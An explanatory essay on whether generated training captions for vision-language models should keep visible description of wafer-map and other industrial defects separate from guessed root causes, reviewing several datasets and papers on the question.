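# Separating visual description from root-cause explanation in generated training data for vision-language models

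## What an image shows and what a causal explanation adds

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a photograph and ask how many people are in the picture, or give it a chart and ask for a summary. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on the subject, divides such a model into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a language model reads and writes text, and a connecting mechanism lets the language model use those vectors as it writes.

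Developers rarely build all of this from nothing. They usually start with a language model and a visual encoder that already work separately, according to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), and then train the two together on pairs of images and text. Most of the pairs come from the web, where a program downloads an image along with whatever text the page's code attaches to it. During training the model sees the image and the first few words of the text, and has to predict the next word. For an image *x* and a text of *n* words *t*, the probability it gives to the whole text is a product of these predictions:

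P(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | *x*) = P(*t*₁ | *x*) · P(*t*₂ | *t*₁, *x*) · … · P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

Training adjusts the model to increase the product of the probabilities it assigns to the words in the training text. Every word enters this product in the same way, whether or not anyone could check it against the image.

Web text is often poor training data because much of it is noisy, ungrammatical or too short to describe the image in detail. One remedy is to have a model write new captions. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) used an existing vision-language model to recaption its web images, and a visual encoder trained on the new captions did slightly better than one trained on the original text.

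Specialised fields have a harder problem because the text often doesn't exist. Xu and Lian (2026), in *WaferSAGE*, found no large public set of questions and answers about defects on silicon wafers. Chip factories also forbid sending their images to outside cloud services, so they need a small model that runs on their own machines. Xu and Lian therefore had a large commercial model write about publicly available images, and trained a small model on that text. Captions or question-answer pairs written by one model and used to train another are called *generated training data*.

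The small model in such a project has usually already had its general training. The project then *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Xu and Lian used a model that Alibaba's Qwen team had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. Xu and Lian's fine-tuning then taught it the field's vocabulary and the form that answers should take. In wafer inspection, that vocabulary includes the names of machines and their faults.

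### One wafer map, described and explained

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a manufacturer builds many chips at once. A machine tests each finished chip by sending a signal into it and reading what comes out (Ezzat, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *A Graph-Theoretic Approach for Spatial Filtering*). Plotting the passes and failures by position gives a *wafer map*, which looks like a disc of small coloured cells. The best-known public collection, WM-811K, contains 811,457 wafer maps. Each cell is 0 for background, 1 for a working chip or 2 for a failed one.

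Take a map on which the failed chips form a ring around the edge. A *description* of it, meaning text that states only what can be seen, might run:

> Failed chips form a band two to three chips wide around the whole edge of the wafer. The centre has almost no failures.

And here is a *cause claim*, a statement that names the process, fault or event behind the pattern (its *root cause*):

> Uneven etching caused the ring at the edge.

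A reader who has the map can check everything in the description. "Failed" corresponds to cells with the value 2. "Closed" and "around the whole edge" describe where those cells lie, and the reader can check the width by counting cells inwards from the rim at a few points. These details all describe the pattern's *morphology*, which is its visible shape, density, texture and extent. In the cause claim, the reader can check "ring" and "edge" in the same way, but not "uneven", "etching" or "caused". Etching is one of several steps that remove or add material on a wafer, and no cell value represents a machine, a temperature or a time of day.

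The rest of the dataset doesn't give the cause either. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (Tolani, 2026) describes its six columns: the map itself, the number of chips, the production lot, the wafer's position in the lot, a training-or-test marker and the failure type. The failure type column only names patterns, such as "Edge-Ring" and "Donut". A model asked to explain why the ring appeared therefore has to rely, in practice, on what it learned in training.

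Description can also be ambiguous. Chu and Chung (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, point out that some maps fall between two pattern names, so a wafer labeled "Center" could just as reasonably be labeled "Donut". But engineers who disagree about the label can argue from the map itself, while those who disagree about whether etching caused the defect need other evidence.

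### Two kinds of hallucination

*Hallucination* is the usual word for model output that its input contradicts or does not support. Both parts of that definition come from research on text generation. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history. A summary of a news article, for example, could contradict the article, which researchers called intrinsic hallucination, or add something that nobody could verify from the article, which they called extrinsic. Later work gave both terms new meanings, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts, so the plainer words "contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer.

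The same two categories apply to images. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as content "either unsupported by or contradictory to" the image. If a model writes that the ring on our wafer has a gap at the lower left, the map contradicts it. A statement that uneven etching caused the ring is an *unsupported claim*, because the map neither shows this nor rules it out.

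A causal claim that the image doesn't support can still be true. Suppose an engineer finds in the process log that the etching tool drifted out of its normal range on the night in question, and that the rings stopped after a repair. The sentence about etching now states a *confirmed cause*, a root cause established by evidence from outside the image, even though the map is unchanged.

In real factories, that outside evidence takes some work to get. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, looked for the origin of one type of defect at a plant in Albany, New York. They had the histories of 787 wafers, each covering hundreds of process steps, and trained a model to predict defect density from a wafer's history. They then compared the model's predictions just before and just after each step. For one badly affected wafer,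 the prediction jumped at two points, and both turned out to be unusually long waits at certain tools, which a wafer map would not show. Even with this evidence, they wrote only of "potential root causes".

Definitions differ on whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to count it as one. Liu and colleagues classify claims as true, false or unknown relative to a chosen reference, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the input or with established knowledge. The etching sentence is consistent with both, since etching can produce such rings, so on a strict reading of this definition it is not a hallucination.

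Liu and colleagues' framing is the most useful of these for causes because it requires specifying what a claim is checked against. The etching claim is unknown if checked against the image alone, but true or false if checked against the plant's records. Most generated training data comes from a model that had only the image, so its claims about causes should be classed as unsupported unless somebody supplies further evidence.

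### Why a perfect description can leave the cause open

A better look at the image sometimes solves this problem, but published accounts of wafer patterns suggest that it often won't. *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) and *A Comparative Analysis of Semiconductor Wafer Map Defect Detection with Image Transformer* (Nath, 2025), both on WM-811K, each list a typical cause for every pattern. Here are three of the patterns side by side.

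| Pattern | Cause in Kim and colleagues | Cause in Nath |
|---|---|---|
| Edge ring | Faulty temperature control in rapid thermal processing or a cold process | Uneven deposition or etching at the edge |
| Donut | Residue that cleaning failed to remove | Misalignment or uneven etching |
| Scratch | Mechanical damage from transfer robots, handling or polishing | Abrasion, mishandling or contact during processing |

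The two lists agree on the scratch but trace the edge ring and the donut to different parts of the factory. Both lists could be right, since several faults can leave the same ring, and neither includes how often each cause occurred. But a model trained on the first list would explain our wafer differently from one trained on the second, and we can't tell from the map which explanation to choose.

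How much this matters depends on the probabilities. Write P(*c* | *x*) for the probability that *c* is the cause, given the image *x*, and assume for simplicity that each wafer has exactly one cause. Someone who sees only the image and names cause *c* will be right with probability P(*c* | *x*). The best they can do is to name the most probable cause every time, so the best possible accuracy from images alone is

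average over images *x* of [ the largest P(*c* | *x*) ]

In a hypothetical factory, edge rings come from etching 50% of the time, from deposition (laying down a thin film of material) 30%, and from wet processing (cleaning or treating the wafer with liquids) 20%. The rings look the same in all three cases. The best strategy is to guess "etching" for every ring, which is wrong half the time. Guessing each cause at random in proportion to how often it occurs is right only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time.

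Suppose 90% of scratches come from mechanical handling (also an invented figure). If the factory's defective wafers are 60% edge rings and 40% scratches, the ceiling for the whole factory is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%. That average combines a 50% ceiling for rings with a 90% ceiling for scratches, so a cause claim about a ring deserves much less trust than one about a scratch.

A larger model can't exceed this ceiling. More knowledge of chip-making may help it learn the probabilities and get closer to 50% on the rings, but the remaining error comes from wafers that look alike and have different histories. A better description can't exceed the ceiling either, because a description can contain no more information than the image. Other evidence can raise the ceiling. Suppose the engineer has a log that reliably shows whether etching was at fault. In half the cases it was, so the cause is certain.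 In the other half, the cause is either deposition or wet processing, at odds of 30 to 20, so the best guess is right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% with the same images.

The probability of each cause depends on the factory and changes over time. A plant that has just replaced its etching tools will have a different mix of causes from the plant next door, and a list of causes from a paper won't reflect either plant's mix.

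### When the pattern does point to a cause

Engineers routinely infer causes from images, and wafer maps would be much less useful if they couldn't. Ezzat and colleagues write that several patterns "can be directly traced to common root causes". One example is the scratch, a thin continuous line of failures whose shape and name both suggest that something was dragged across the surface. When one cause accounts for nearly all cases of a pattern, naming it is a sound inference, and leaving it out would omit useful information. Kim and colleagues also give a practical reason for naming causes. Engineers respond to a scratch by inspecting the handling equipment and to a cluster of failures at the edge by adjusting a heating step, so confusing the two wastes time in the wrong part of the plant.

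An image can also contain evidence that nobody would think to describe. Tolani erased every failed chip from a set of WM-811K maps, leaving only the layout of chips on the wafer, and trained a classifier to predict the failure pattern. On edge rings it scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.97 when the failures were visible. He suggests that some layouts may go through processes prone to certain defects, or that the classifier may have found a quirk of the dataset. If the first explanation is right, the layout alone contains information about how a wafer was made, which a model could use to judge causes.

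But even strong patterns tend to identify a cause only up to some level of detail. "Mechanical damage" is a safe reading of a scratch, but Kim and colleagues' entry covers transfer robots, handling and polishing, and an engineer needs to know which one to fix. The familiar reading can also be wrong. Engineers usually attribute lopsided defects to random problems such as stray particles, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Techniques To Identify And Correct Asymmetric Wafer Map Defects*, which reports a simulation that produced one without any particles. In the simulation, a warped wafer went through a uniform deposition step, and the electrical resistance went out of specification at the far edges along only one axis because of the direction of the metal lines.

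One view is that generated training data should keep description and cause in separate texts, as Xu and Lian did, so that a model doesn't learn to report guesses as observations. Another is that causes should stay in the descriptions, because engineers want explanations from such a model and informed guesses are often good. A third option is to keep the causes only if whoever produces the text either marks each one as an inference or supplies logs and test results that could confirm it.

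## The case for keeping description and cause apart

Xu and Lian wanted a model that could explain defects as well as name them. An ordinary classifier only gives a wafer map a label such as "Edge-Ring", so an engineer must still work out exactly where the failures lie and why they happened. Xu and Lian therefore kept causes in their training data, but had Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model, describe location and shape in one text and discuss causes in another. They write that this separation "prevents models from conflating visual observations with speculative process explanations".

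The worry makes sense given how these models learn. Training on a caption such as "Uneven etching caused the ring at the edge" raises the probability of the word "etching" whenever the model describes a similar ring. If the texts are separate, each can come with its own question, and the model learns two different things:

P(description | image, "What is visible?")

P(cause | image, "Why did it happen?")

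The word "etching" now appears only in answers to the question about cause. The guess is no more accurate, because etching still causes only half the rings in our hypothetical factory. But the training data no longer contains examples that answer a request for a description with a cause.

### From public wafer maps to training questions

The raw material was two public collections, WM-811K and MixedWM38, which covers 38 defect classes and includes maps with several patterns at once. Both contain doubtful labels. To find them, Xu and Lian ran every map through an encoder that turns it into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for maps that look alike. Within each labeled category, the K-means algorithm then grouped the maps into clusters. When one category splits into several clusters, either the label covers several subtypes or some of the labels are wrong. From each cluster they took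 some maps near the centre, as typical examples, and some far from it, to include unusual ones. (Wrong labels would probably collect far from the centre too, and they don't explain how they told the two apart.)

This cleaning can help pattern names match their maps, but it can't help with causes, because identical rings from different faults end up in the same cluster.

Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four texts about each map:

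| Text | What the prompt asks for | Instruction about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Full analysis | Defect type, location, appearance and cause | Give a brief insight "if pattern suggests clear cause" |
| Spatial only | Location and appearance | "Do not include root cause analysis" |
| Root cause only | Possible faults, the most likely type of equipment, and a list of specific causes | Write about nothing else |
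| Structured JSON | A version in a format that programs can read | The paper prints no prompt for this text |

The spatial-only prompt also has no instruction to name the defect type. This is useful because the name "Scratch" already partly implies a cause, and a writer doesn't need it to report only patterns, shapes, density and texture.

The root-cause prompt is more troubling. It has Gemini name the kind of equipment most likely involved and gives six examples (lithography, etching, deposition, polishing, wet processing and handling), but nothing in it indicates that the map might not be enough to tell. Only the full-analysis prompt, which produces text that mixes causes with descriptions, explicitly allows Gemini to leave the cause out.

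Next, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, converted the descriptions into rubrics, which list the terms that an answer must contain or must avoid. Each rubric has separate lists for location, morphology and root cause. DeepSeek was instructed to work from the written analysis, so a cause that Gemini had guessed could become a term that every correct answer must include.

The last step turned the rubrics and the full analyses into 8 to 10 question-answer pairs per map. The prompt asks for:

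- one or two pairs on the defect type
- two or three on location
- two or three on morphology
- one or two on the root cause
- one or two yes-or-no checks

The questions must not name the defect, because an engineer with a new map wouldn't know it yet and "Where is the scratch?" gives away part of the answer. Each question-answer pair is also tagged as spatial, morphology, root cause or consistency. Xu and Lian report about 29,000 training examples. If the question writer kept to its quotas, roughly 3,000 to 7,000 of these (between a tenth and a quarter) are about causes.

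### What separate texts make possible

The most obvious benefit is in testing, because a single score for description and cause together doesn't show which part failed. Suppose one model describes 90% of maps correctly and names the right cause for 50%, while another manages 75% and 60%. If the two kinds of error are independent, both models get everything right on 45% of maps and so receive the same combined score, even though the first is the better choice for an engineer who mainly needs to know where the failures are.

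Separate texts are also easier to repair. A plant might build a training set with 1,000 edge rings and then find that Gemini's causes for them are unreliable. If the causes have their own tagged entries, the plant can delete those and keep all 1,000 descriptions. If each caption mixes description and cause, as in "Uneven etching caused the ring at the edge", the plant has to rewrite the captions one by one or throw out good descriptions along with bad guesses.

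Keeping description and cause apart also helps the person who uses the finished model. An operator who asks where the failures lie may only want to decide which chips to test again. If the answer mentions etching, the operator may report that as a finding from the map, and an engineer may spend a day on the wrong machine. A user who wants a guess at the cause can still ask for one.

Perhaps the most lasting benefit of separation is that descriptions stay accurate longer than explanations. A description of a band of failures as two or three chips wide will still be accurate in ten years, but the explanation may change next week if somebody reads the log and finds that the fault was in wet processing. With separate texts, a second plant with a different mix of causes could also reuse every description and supply its own explanations.

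Most of these benefits are for the people who maintain the data and use the answers, so they would remain even if separation had no effect on what a model learns. But the claim that separation prevents conflation is about the trained model, and Xu and Lian didn't train a second model on mixed text to test it.

### Where causes get back in

The separation is also incomplete. The spatial-only prompt is strict, but the model that writes the questions works from the rubrics and the full analyses, where Gemini may add a cause. That model can therefore have "ring at the edge" and "uneven etching" in its input while it writes an answer about location. Its guidelines keep the defect type out of the questions but don't keep causes out of answers about location or shape. Some of those answers may well read "a ring at the edge, typical of uneven etching" and carry the tag "spatial". If so, a plant that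 deleted every root-cause pair would still have some guessed causes in its data. Xu and Lian don't report how often this happens.

The condition "if pattern suggests clear cause" is sensible, but it leaves Gemini to decide what counts as clear. A model that learned from one published list of causes could easily treat the cause of an edge ring as settled.

The root-cause texts also have no better source than the descriptions. The same model wrote both from the same image, without process logs or repair records. Putting a guess in its own text makes it easier to find and remove but no more likely to be right, and the "root cause" tag doesn't mark it as a guess. Xu and Lian acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that Gemini's limitations may carry over into their training data.

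A stricter version would take little extra work, since the spatial-only texts already exist. The question writer could produce the pairs on location and morphology from those texts alone, and the pairs on causes in a separate run.

*SemiFA* (2026) describes a system that writes failure-analysis reports for chip factories. Its training set pairs 930 images with reports written by a language model. The model's prompt included the defect class, the physical mechanism and a severity label, plus background that the first author had prepared from seven years in the industry, so the model didn't have to guess the cause from the image. Each report follows a template that separates morphology from root-cause hypotheses and their supporting evidence. The information in the prompt is a better source of causes than Gemini's unaided guess, but the first author reviewed the reports for plausibility, which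 is a weaker standard than confirmation. For example, a report that blamed uneven etching for an edge ring would be plausible even if wet processing had caused the ring.

### Seen and inferred in other caption pipelines

Dataset builders gave similar instructions to human caption writers before models took over the work. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) reprints several sets of guidelines. One set prohibits describing "things that might have happened in the future or past", which would exclude most causes. The looser guidelines for XM3600, a multilingual dataset, allow reasonable assumptions as long as nothing in the image contradicts them, so a writer may call a mixed group of adults and children "families". This rule excludes contradicted claims but would allow unsupported ones, such as the caption "Uneven etching caused the ring".

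Developers now give models stricter captioning instructions, sometimes for hundreds of millions of images. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes an image generator whose developers recaptioned 450 million pictures so that each caption would clearly match its image. In a later training stage, they told the caption writer not to infer intent, emotion, backstory or function without visible support. *BioCAP* (2025), which trains a model on images of different species, limits its captions to visible traits such as colour, pattern, shape and texture, which are very close to morphology in wafer inspection. The *AnyCap Project* (2025), a dataset for teaching models to follow captioning instructions, has a guideline against guessing what happened before or after the picture. *Pristine Models* (2026) tells Gemini 3.1 Pro to "describe only what is clearly visible" but also gives it the name of the main subject,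 so the captions don't rest on the image alone.

The practice isn't universal. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) used five prompts for one large dataset. One asks for a factual description, and another asks what emotions the people in the picture convey.

It's also unclear how well such instructions work. For *ShareGPT4V* (2023), researchers told the vision version of GPT-4 to describe only what it could determine confidently, then trained other models on its captions. In sample captions from those models, construction cranes are "hinting at ongoing development", and the name carved into a pumpkin is "perhaps indicating" the family that owns it. Both guesses are reasonable, but they go beyond what the pictures show. We can't tell from a few samples how common this is, or whether the models learned it from GPT-4's captions or from their earlier training.

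*Mage-VL* (2026), by Microsoft's Mage Team, describes how Qwen3-VL-32B captioned about 350 million images. The team tried to control the captions' wording directly. An earlier prompt told the caption writer to infer the time of day or season, but the final prompt requires every statement to be verifiable from the image alone and bans "suggests", "indicates" and "implies" in all their forms. One of its examples corrects "open mouth indicating speech" to "open mouth", which removes the inference and keeps the observation, as a wafer description should.

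But the prompt also bans "appears", "likely" and "possibly", and its corrections for these words remove the doubt but keep the claim. For example, "The surface appears rough" becomes "The surface is rough". A caption writer that followed this example could turn "a ring, possibly from uneven etching" into "an unevenly etched ring", which contains no banned word but is worse training text than the original. The rule about verifiable statements should exclude the new version, but only if the writer recognises that etching isn't visible. The checklist at the end of the prompt doesn't test for this because it covers only wording and style.

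The team revised its prompt over ten rounds. GPT-5 scored the captions for completeness, redundancy, coherence and accurate transcription of text, and a human reviewer approved or rejected each change. Captions from the final prompt improved the model's results on documents, charts and general visual reasoning. This mildly supports strict description, but the revisions changed style and coverage at the same time, and none of the four scores measures unsupported claims.

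A prompt can also give inferences their own section instead of banning them. *MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1.8 million reasoning problems with images, most of them mathematical. Its caption prompt includes the instruction "Separate What is Seen from What is Inferred". The caption writer lists visible components in one section and uses another for properties that come from the question's text or the conventions of the field. For example, the second section might record that a person is a teacher because the question says so. A further section lists anything illegible or unclear, which gives the writer a way to admit doubt. Gemini's root-cause prompt did not provide one.

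Two details weaken the scheme. The "domain conventions" category is broad enough to include the belief that edge rings come from etching. The prompt also gives a button that "triggers" a pop-up window as an example of a visible relationship, although a single screenshot usually can't establish that causal claim. Lin and colleagues didn't test the separation itself, but they found that adding captions to the training text made almost no difference once the worked solutions were good.

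In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) used strict description for a different purpose, to screen questions for a test of visual reasoning. They wanted to remove those a model could answer without the picture. For each candidate question, one model wrote a detailed caption, under instructions not to answer the question or infer anything "not visibly supported". A second model then tried five times to answer from the caption alone, and they discarded the question if it succeeded at least three times. If the first model had added its own inferences to the caption, it would have done part of the second model's reasoning, and the question would have looked easier than it was.

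The same method could be useful for wafer maps. One model would receive the spatial-only text, another would receive the map, and each would give a cause. If they nearly always agree, the image adds little to the explanation beyond the description, and the cause comes from general knowledge about such patterns. Captions that mix description and cause would spoil this comparison, because the text would already contain the cause.

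### Findings and impression in radiology

Radiologists divided their reports in a similar way long before vision-language models existed. *Gla-AI4BioMed at RRG24* (2024) explains that the findings section contains what the radiologist observes in the image, and the impression section contains conclusions and recommendations. For a chest X-ray, the findings might include a hazy area in the lower left lung, and the impression might give pneumonia as the likely explanation.

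Some automated systems keep this division. *RadEyeVideo* (2025), which gives a model a video of where a radiologist looked on an X-ray, treats the two sections as separate tasks:

*Y*_F = *f*_F(*T*, *V*, *E*)

*Y*_I = *f*_I(*T*, *F*, *V*, *E*)

Here *Y*_F is the findings text and *Y*_I the impression. *T* stands for the instructions, *V* for the video frames, *E* for three example reports and *F* for the findings from the original report. The impression depends on the findings, but not vice versa. In Xu and Lian's method, which lacks this safeguard, the full analysis can introduce a cause into every answer the question writer produces.

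With two sections, a program can also check one against the other. In *Enhancing LLMs for Impression Generation in Radiology Reports through a Multi-Agent System* (2024), one model writes an impression from the findings. A second model checks whether each finding in the impression matches the findings section in size, location, severity and progression, and returns the impression for revision if it doesn't. This would catch an impression that calls a small shadow large, but not a wrong diagnosis that fits the findings. A similar check on wafer reports could reject "robot arm scratched the surface" when the description mentions only a ring, but it would accept any of etching, deposition or wet processing as the cause.

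Radiology also gives a reason to keep the interpretations. *HIST-AID* (2024), a system that uses patients' earlier reports to help with diagnosis, did much better with text from the impressions than with text from the findings. Using both helped further when the system had all the earlier reports. The researchers could make this comparison because the reports have separate sections. But the result may not carry over to Gemini's guesses about wafers. A radiologist may know the patient's history and have earlier scans, so an impression can contain information that the current image lacks.

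Even in radiology, the line between observing and interpreting isn't sharp. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) prints a medical model's reasoning about a chest X-ray, which labels the findings "objective observations" and the impression "clinical interpretation". The listed observations include that the angles at the base of the lungs aren't blunted, "so no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs). The absence of fluid is an inference from the visible shape of the angles. Yet radiologists routinely write about effusions in their findings, and *UR²-MLLM* (2026) lists "effusion", next to "clear" and "enlarged", among the words that help a program recognise findings in reports without a labeled findings section. When an inference is reliable enough, experts start to treat it as something they see, as seems to have happened with the word "scratch" in chip factories.

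Some unsupported claims look like plain description. Radiologists often write that something is "unchanged" or "stable compared to previous study", which is proper when they have the earlier scan. But *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) found that models trained on such reports without the earlier scans make up comparisons, even for patients who have never had a scan before. Words like "unchanged" can appear in the findings section, so separating findings from impression would leave them in the training text.

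## The case for keeping causes in the training text

An engineer with a perfect description of an edge ring still doesn't know which machine to stop. Most inspection systems only draw a box around a defect and name its type. In *Automated Defect Report Generation for Enhanced Industrial Quality Control*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too little for a producer who has to understand the defect and decide what to do about it. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Triad*, similarly complain that existing methods "fall short of understanding the causes of these defects". They argue that defects come from production problems, such as an impure material or a faulty machine, and that a model misses this when it treats a defect as an isolated visual pattern.

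Another argument is that labels contain too little information to learn from. *EIAD* (2025) notes that most defect datasets contain only class names and defect outlines, without the richer text that a vision-language model needs. That is a good reason to write more text, but not necessarily to write about causes. The four tasks that *EIAD* adds cover only whether there is a defect, its approximate location, its exact location and its type.

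The last argument is that people routinely infer causes from appearance. Engineers work out what scratched a wafer from the marks, and everyone infers rain from wet pavement. If informed guessing is useful, the argument goes, a model should see examples of it in training.

### Reports with causes, effects and remedies

Xie and colleagues made two reports for each image they took from two public collections, one of steel and one of 15 common products and materials. The "Easy" report fills in a template with the defect's size, type and position. The "Hard" report adds its effects, causes or remedies. People with a background in industrial production or materials wrote the additions, with help from sources such as Wikipedia, and front-line factory workers checked them. The writers had to consider the material and the defect's appearance. They were supposed to favour the parts they felt confident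 about and could leave others out, but Xu and Lian's root-cause prompt didn't give Gemini the option of leaving parts out. Xie and colleagues' writers worked from the picture and general references, without production records for the items shown.

Three existing models were then trained to write each kind of report. On both collections, all three named the defect type more accurately after training on Hard reports, by 1.4 to 15.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on steel, where VisualBERT's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 65.5%. Human raters also found the descriptions of size, place and type slightly more accurate in five of the six comparisons and equally accurate in the sixth, though they read only 50 reports per model.

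This is evidence that text about causes doesn't have to damage description, and may improve it. However, the Hard reports also contain effects and remedies, and they are more varied, with 14% duplicates compared with about half of the Easy reports. Advice on how to treat a scratch gives a model more words to associate with scratches, whether or not the report mentions a cause. A version with effects and remedies but no causes would have helped to isolate the effect of including causes.

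The models were much worse at the added information. Raters accepted it in 87% of the human-written reports on steel and 83% of those on other materials, but in no more than 38% of the reports from the three existing models. Xie and colleagues say this is because such information is hard to get from images alone. Their own model reached 58% on steel and 49% on other materials with the help of text from ChatGPT about each candidate defect type on the given material. ChatGPT never saw the image, so it supplied general knowledge about a type of defect. The raters had no production records, so they could only judge whether a cause was plausible.

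### Linking a defect to a production step

Li and colleagues trained their model, Triad, on text that connects defects to steps in manufacturing. For images with captions, they gave a GPT model the caption and a description of how the product is made, and it wrote reasoning that linked the two. The team then removed hallucinated or mistaken examples by hand. In one example of its output, Triad identifies a violation of the colour-coding step because a cable contains two blue wires when the process calls for three different colours.

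That answer has better support than a guess from the picture alone, because the model's input includes the rule that somebody broke. But the input only describes how production should go and doesn't record what went wrong. The second blue wire might be there because a worker picked up the wrong spool or a supplier mislabeled the spool.

The test results are hard to interpret. ChatGPT also wrote the process descriptions for the tests, from each product's name and a caption of a normal item. On the 15-product collection, adding these descriptions made all nine general-purpose models worse at detecting defects, and GPT-4o fell from 82.2% to 67.9%. Triad rose from 91.2% to 92.6%, which suggests that its training taught it to use such text or at least kept the text from hurting its performance. But Myriad, an earlier inspection model without this training, also improved, from 79.3% to 81.5%. The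 models only had to say whether the product had a defect, so the scores don't measure how often Triad's explanations were right.

### Causes in a million captions

*Towards Open-Vocabulary Industrial Defect Understanding with a Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset* (Ni, Chen and Yang, 2025) describes IMDD-1M, the largest dataset in this group, as 1.24 million image-text pairs. About two thirds of the images are the WM-811K wafer maps. The caption template covers the product, material, defect type, location and morphology, and ends with "potentially caused by [Root Cause]". Every caption that follows the template therefore expresses the same degree of doubt about the cause, whether the defect is a scratch with one usual cause or an edge ring with several.

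Ni and colleagues employed 23 annotators with 5 to 15 years of experience in quality control. One annotator outlined the defect and wrote the caption, a second checked it, and a panel of at least three experts settled disagreements, which arose in 18.3% of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators was 0.87 for the defect's class and 0.81 for its outline. Ni and colleagues report no agreement score for causes. The work took 66,287 hours, or a little over three minutes per image, which is enough time to check a caption but not to investigate a fault. To identify causes for the wafer maps, the experts would also have needed factory records that WM-811K doesn't contain.

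It's unclear how many captions in IMDD-1M name a cause. None of the six sample captions in the paper does. One describes fine cracks in a solar panel and warns that they may shorten its life, which goes beyond what the image shows but is a consequence, not a cause. In a later supplement, Ni and colleagues write that a component called the Implicit Captioner produced the captions in the public release. In the original paper, they say this component produces a list of 768 numbers that stands in for a caption, and they don't explain how it would write sentences. They also left evaluating captioning to future work, so IMDD-1M provides no evidence yet on whether including causes helps.

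### Causes attached to a class

*SteelDefectX* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2026) merges four public collections of steel surface images into a set of 7,778 images in 25 classes. Its text about each class as a whole includes possible causes, such as faults in rolling or foreign material in the steel, while its texts about single images describe only visible attributes.

| Text | Attached to | Content |
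|---|---|---|
| T0 | Class | Name only |
| T1 | Class | Name, typical appearance and possible causes |
| T2 | Image | Free description of the visible defect |
| T3 | Image | Nine fields, including type, shape, position and number of defects |
| T4 | Image | The information in T3 as sentences with a fixed pattern |

The team drafted the class texts by hand from knowledge of steelmaking and refined them with descriptions from a language model. For the free descriptions, GPT-4o wrote four candidates per image. A program dropped near-duplicates and scored the rest on whether they mentioned shape, size, depth, position and contrast, and on how much they differed from one another:

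score = 0.6 × (dimensions mentioned ÷ 5) + 0.4 × (average difference from the other candidates)

If no candidate mentioned at least four of the five dimensions, a further prompt asked about each aspect separately.

This score doesn't reward accuracy, and a candidate with an invented detail might even gain points for being different. Accuracy therefore depended on two annotators, who spent about 275 hours on the descriptions and revised about 65% of them, or roughly 5,000. Some revisions only standardised the terminology, so 65% isn't an error rate, but generated text can clearly need a lot of work even when it is limited to what the image shows. The annotators could check a shape or position by looking at the image, but they couldn't have checked a cause that way.

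Attaching a cause to a class makes a weaker claim than attaching it to an image. Compare these two sentences:

> Uneven etching can cause edge rings.

> Uneven etching caused this edge ring.

In our hypothetical factory, where etching causes half the rings, attaching the second sentence to each of 1,000 ring images would produce 500 false statements. Attaching the first sentence to the class would produce one true statement, which a process engineer can check without knowing the history of any particular wafer. The class text can also list deposition and wet processing as other possible causes, whereas a text about a single image has to name one cause if each ring has only one.

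The weaker claim is also less useful, particularly for a mixed class. Zhao and colleagues merged classes that looked alike and had similar meanings, and they note that images of inclusions (foreign material in the steel) vary a lot because these defects form in different ways. A list of causes for such a class can be correct and still leave an engineer to work out which one applies. The distinction is also lost if developers shorten "can cause" to "caused by" and paste the class text under every image, because they are then making 7,778 claims about individual images again.

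### What the steel results say about causes

Zhao and colleagues tested their texts with CLIP and related models, which don't write anything. These models convert images and texts into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. To classify an image, the model compares it with one text for each class and picks the closest match:

predicted class = the class *k* for which similarity(image, text of *k*) is highest

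The researchers could therefore train a model on one kind of text and test it with another. CLIP trained on the nine-field texts scored 90.75% when the class texts contained only names and 77.62% when they also contained typical appearance and possible causes.

The model's 13-point drop may not be due to the causes, because the fuller text also adds visual attributes, is longer, and looks less like the text the model was trained on. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to this last difference. The drop disappears for the larger of two versions of Long-CLIP, a variant designed for long texts. Averaged over three runs, it scored 93.1% with names alone and 93.2% with the fuller text. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Long-CLIP still fell from 90.0% to 84.1%.

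Another experiment is more favourable to the fuller text. The team trained Long-CLIP on each kind of text and tested it on two unfamiliar datasets, one of aluminium and one of steel tubes. Every test used the same prompt, which contained only the class name. These are the accuracies for three of the training texts.

| Test images | Long-CLIP model | Names only (T0) | Class text with causes (T1) | Free description (T2) |
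|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Smaller | 15.6% | 18.0% | 22.6% |
| Aluminium | Larger | 12.9% | 20.4% | 29.0% |
| Steel tubes | Smaller | 31.5% | 33.3% | 43.4% |
| Steel tubes | Larger | 28.3% | 33.8% | 40.2% |

The class text with causes beat plain names every time, which fits the complaint that labels contain too little information. But the free descriptions, which are about visible features, did even better, so much of the benefit of richer text seems to be available without causes, at least for recognising defects. The researchers didn't compare the class text with an otherwise identical version that left out causes, so the results don't isolate the effect of causes.

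### Guessing as a skill to train

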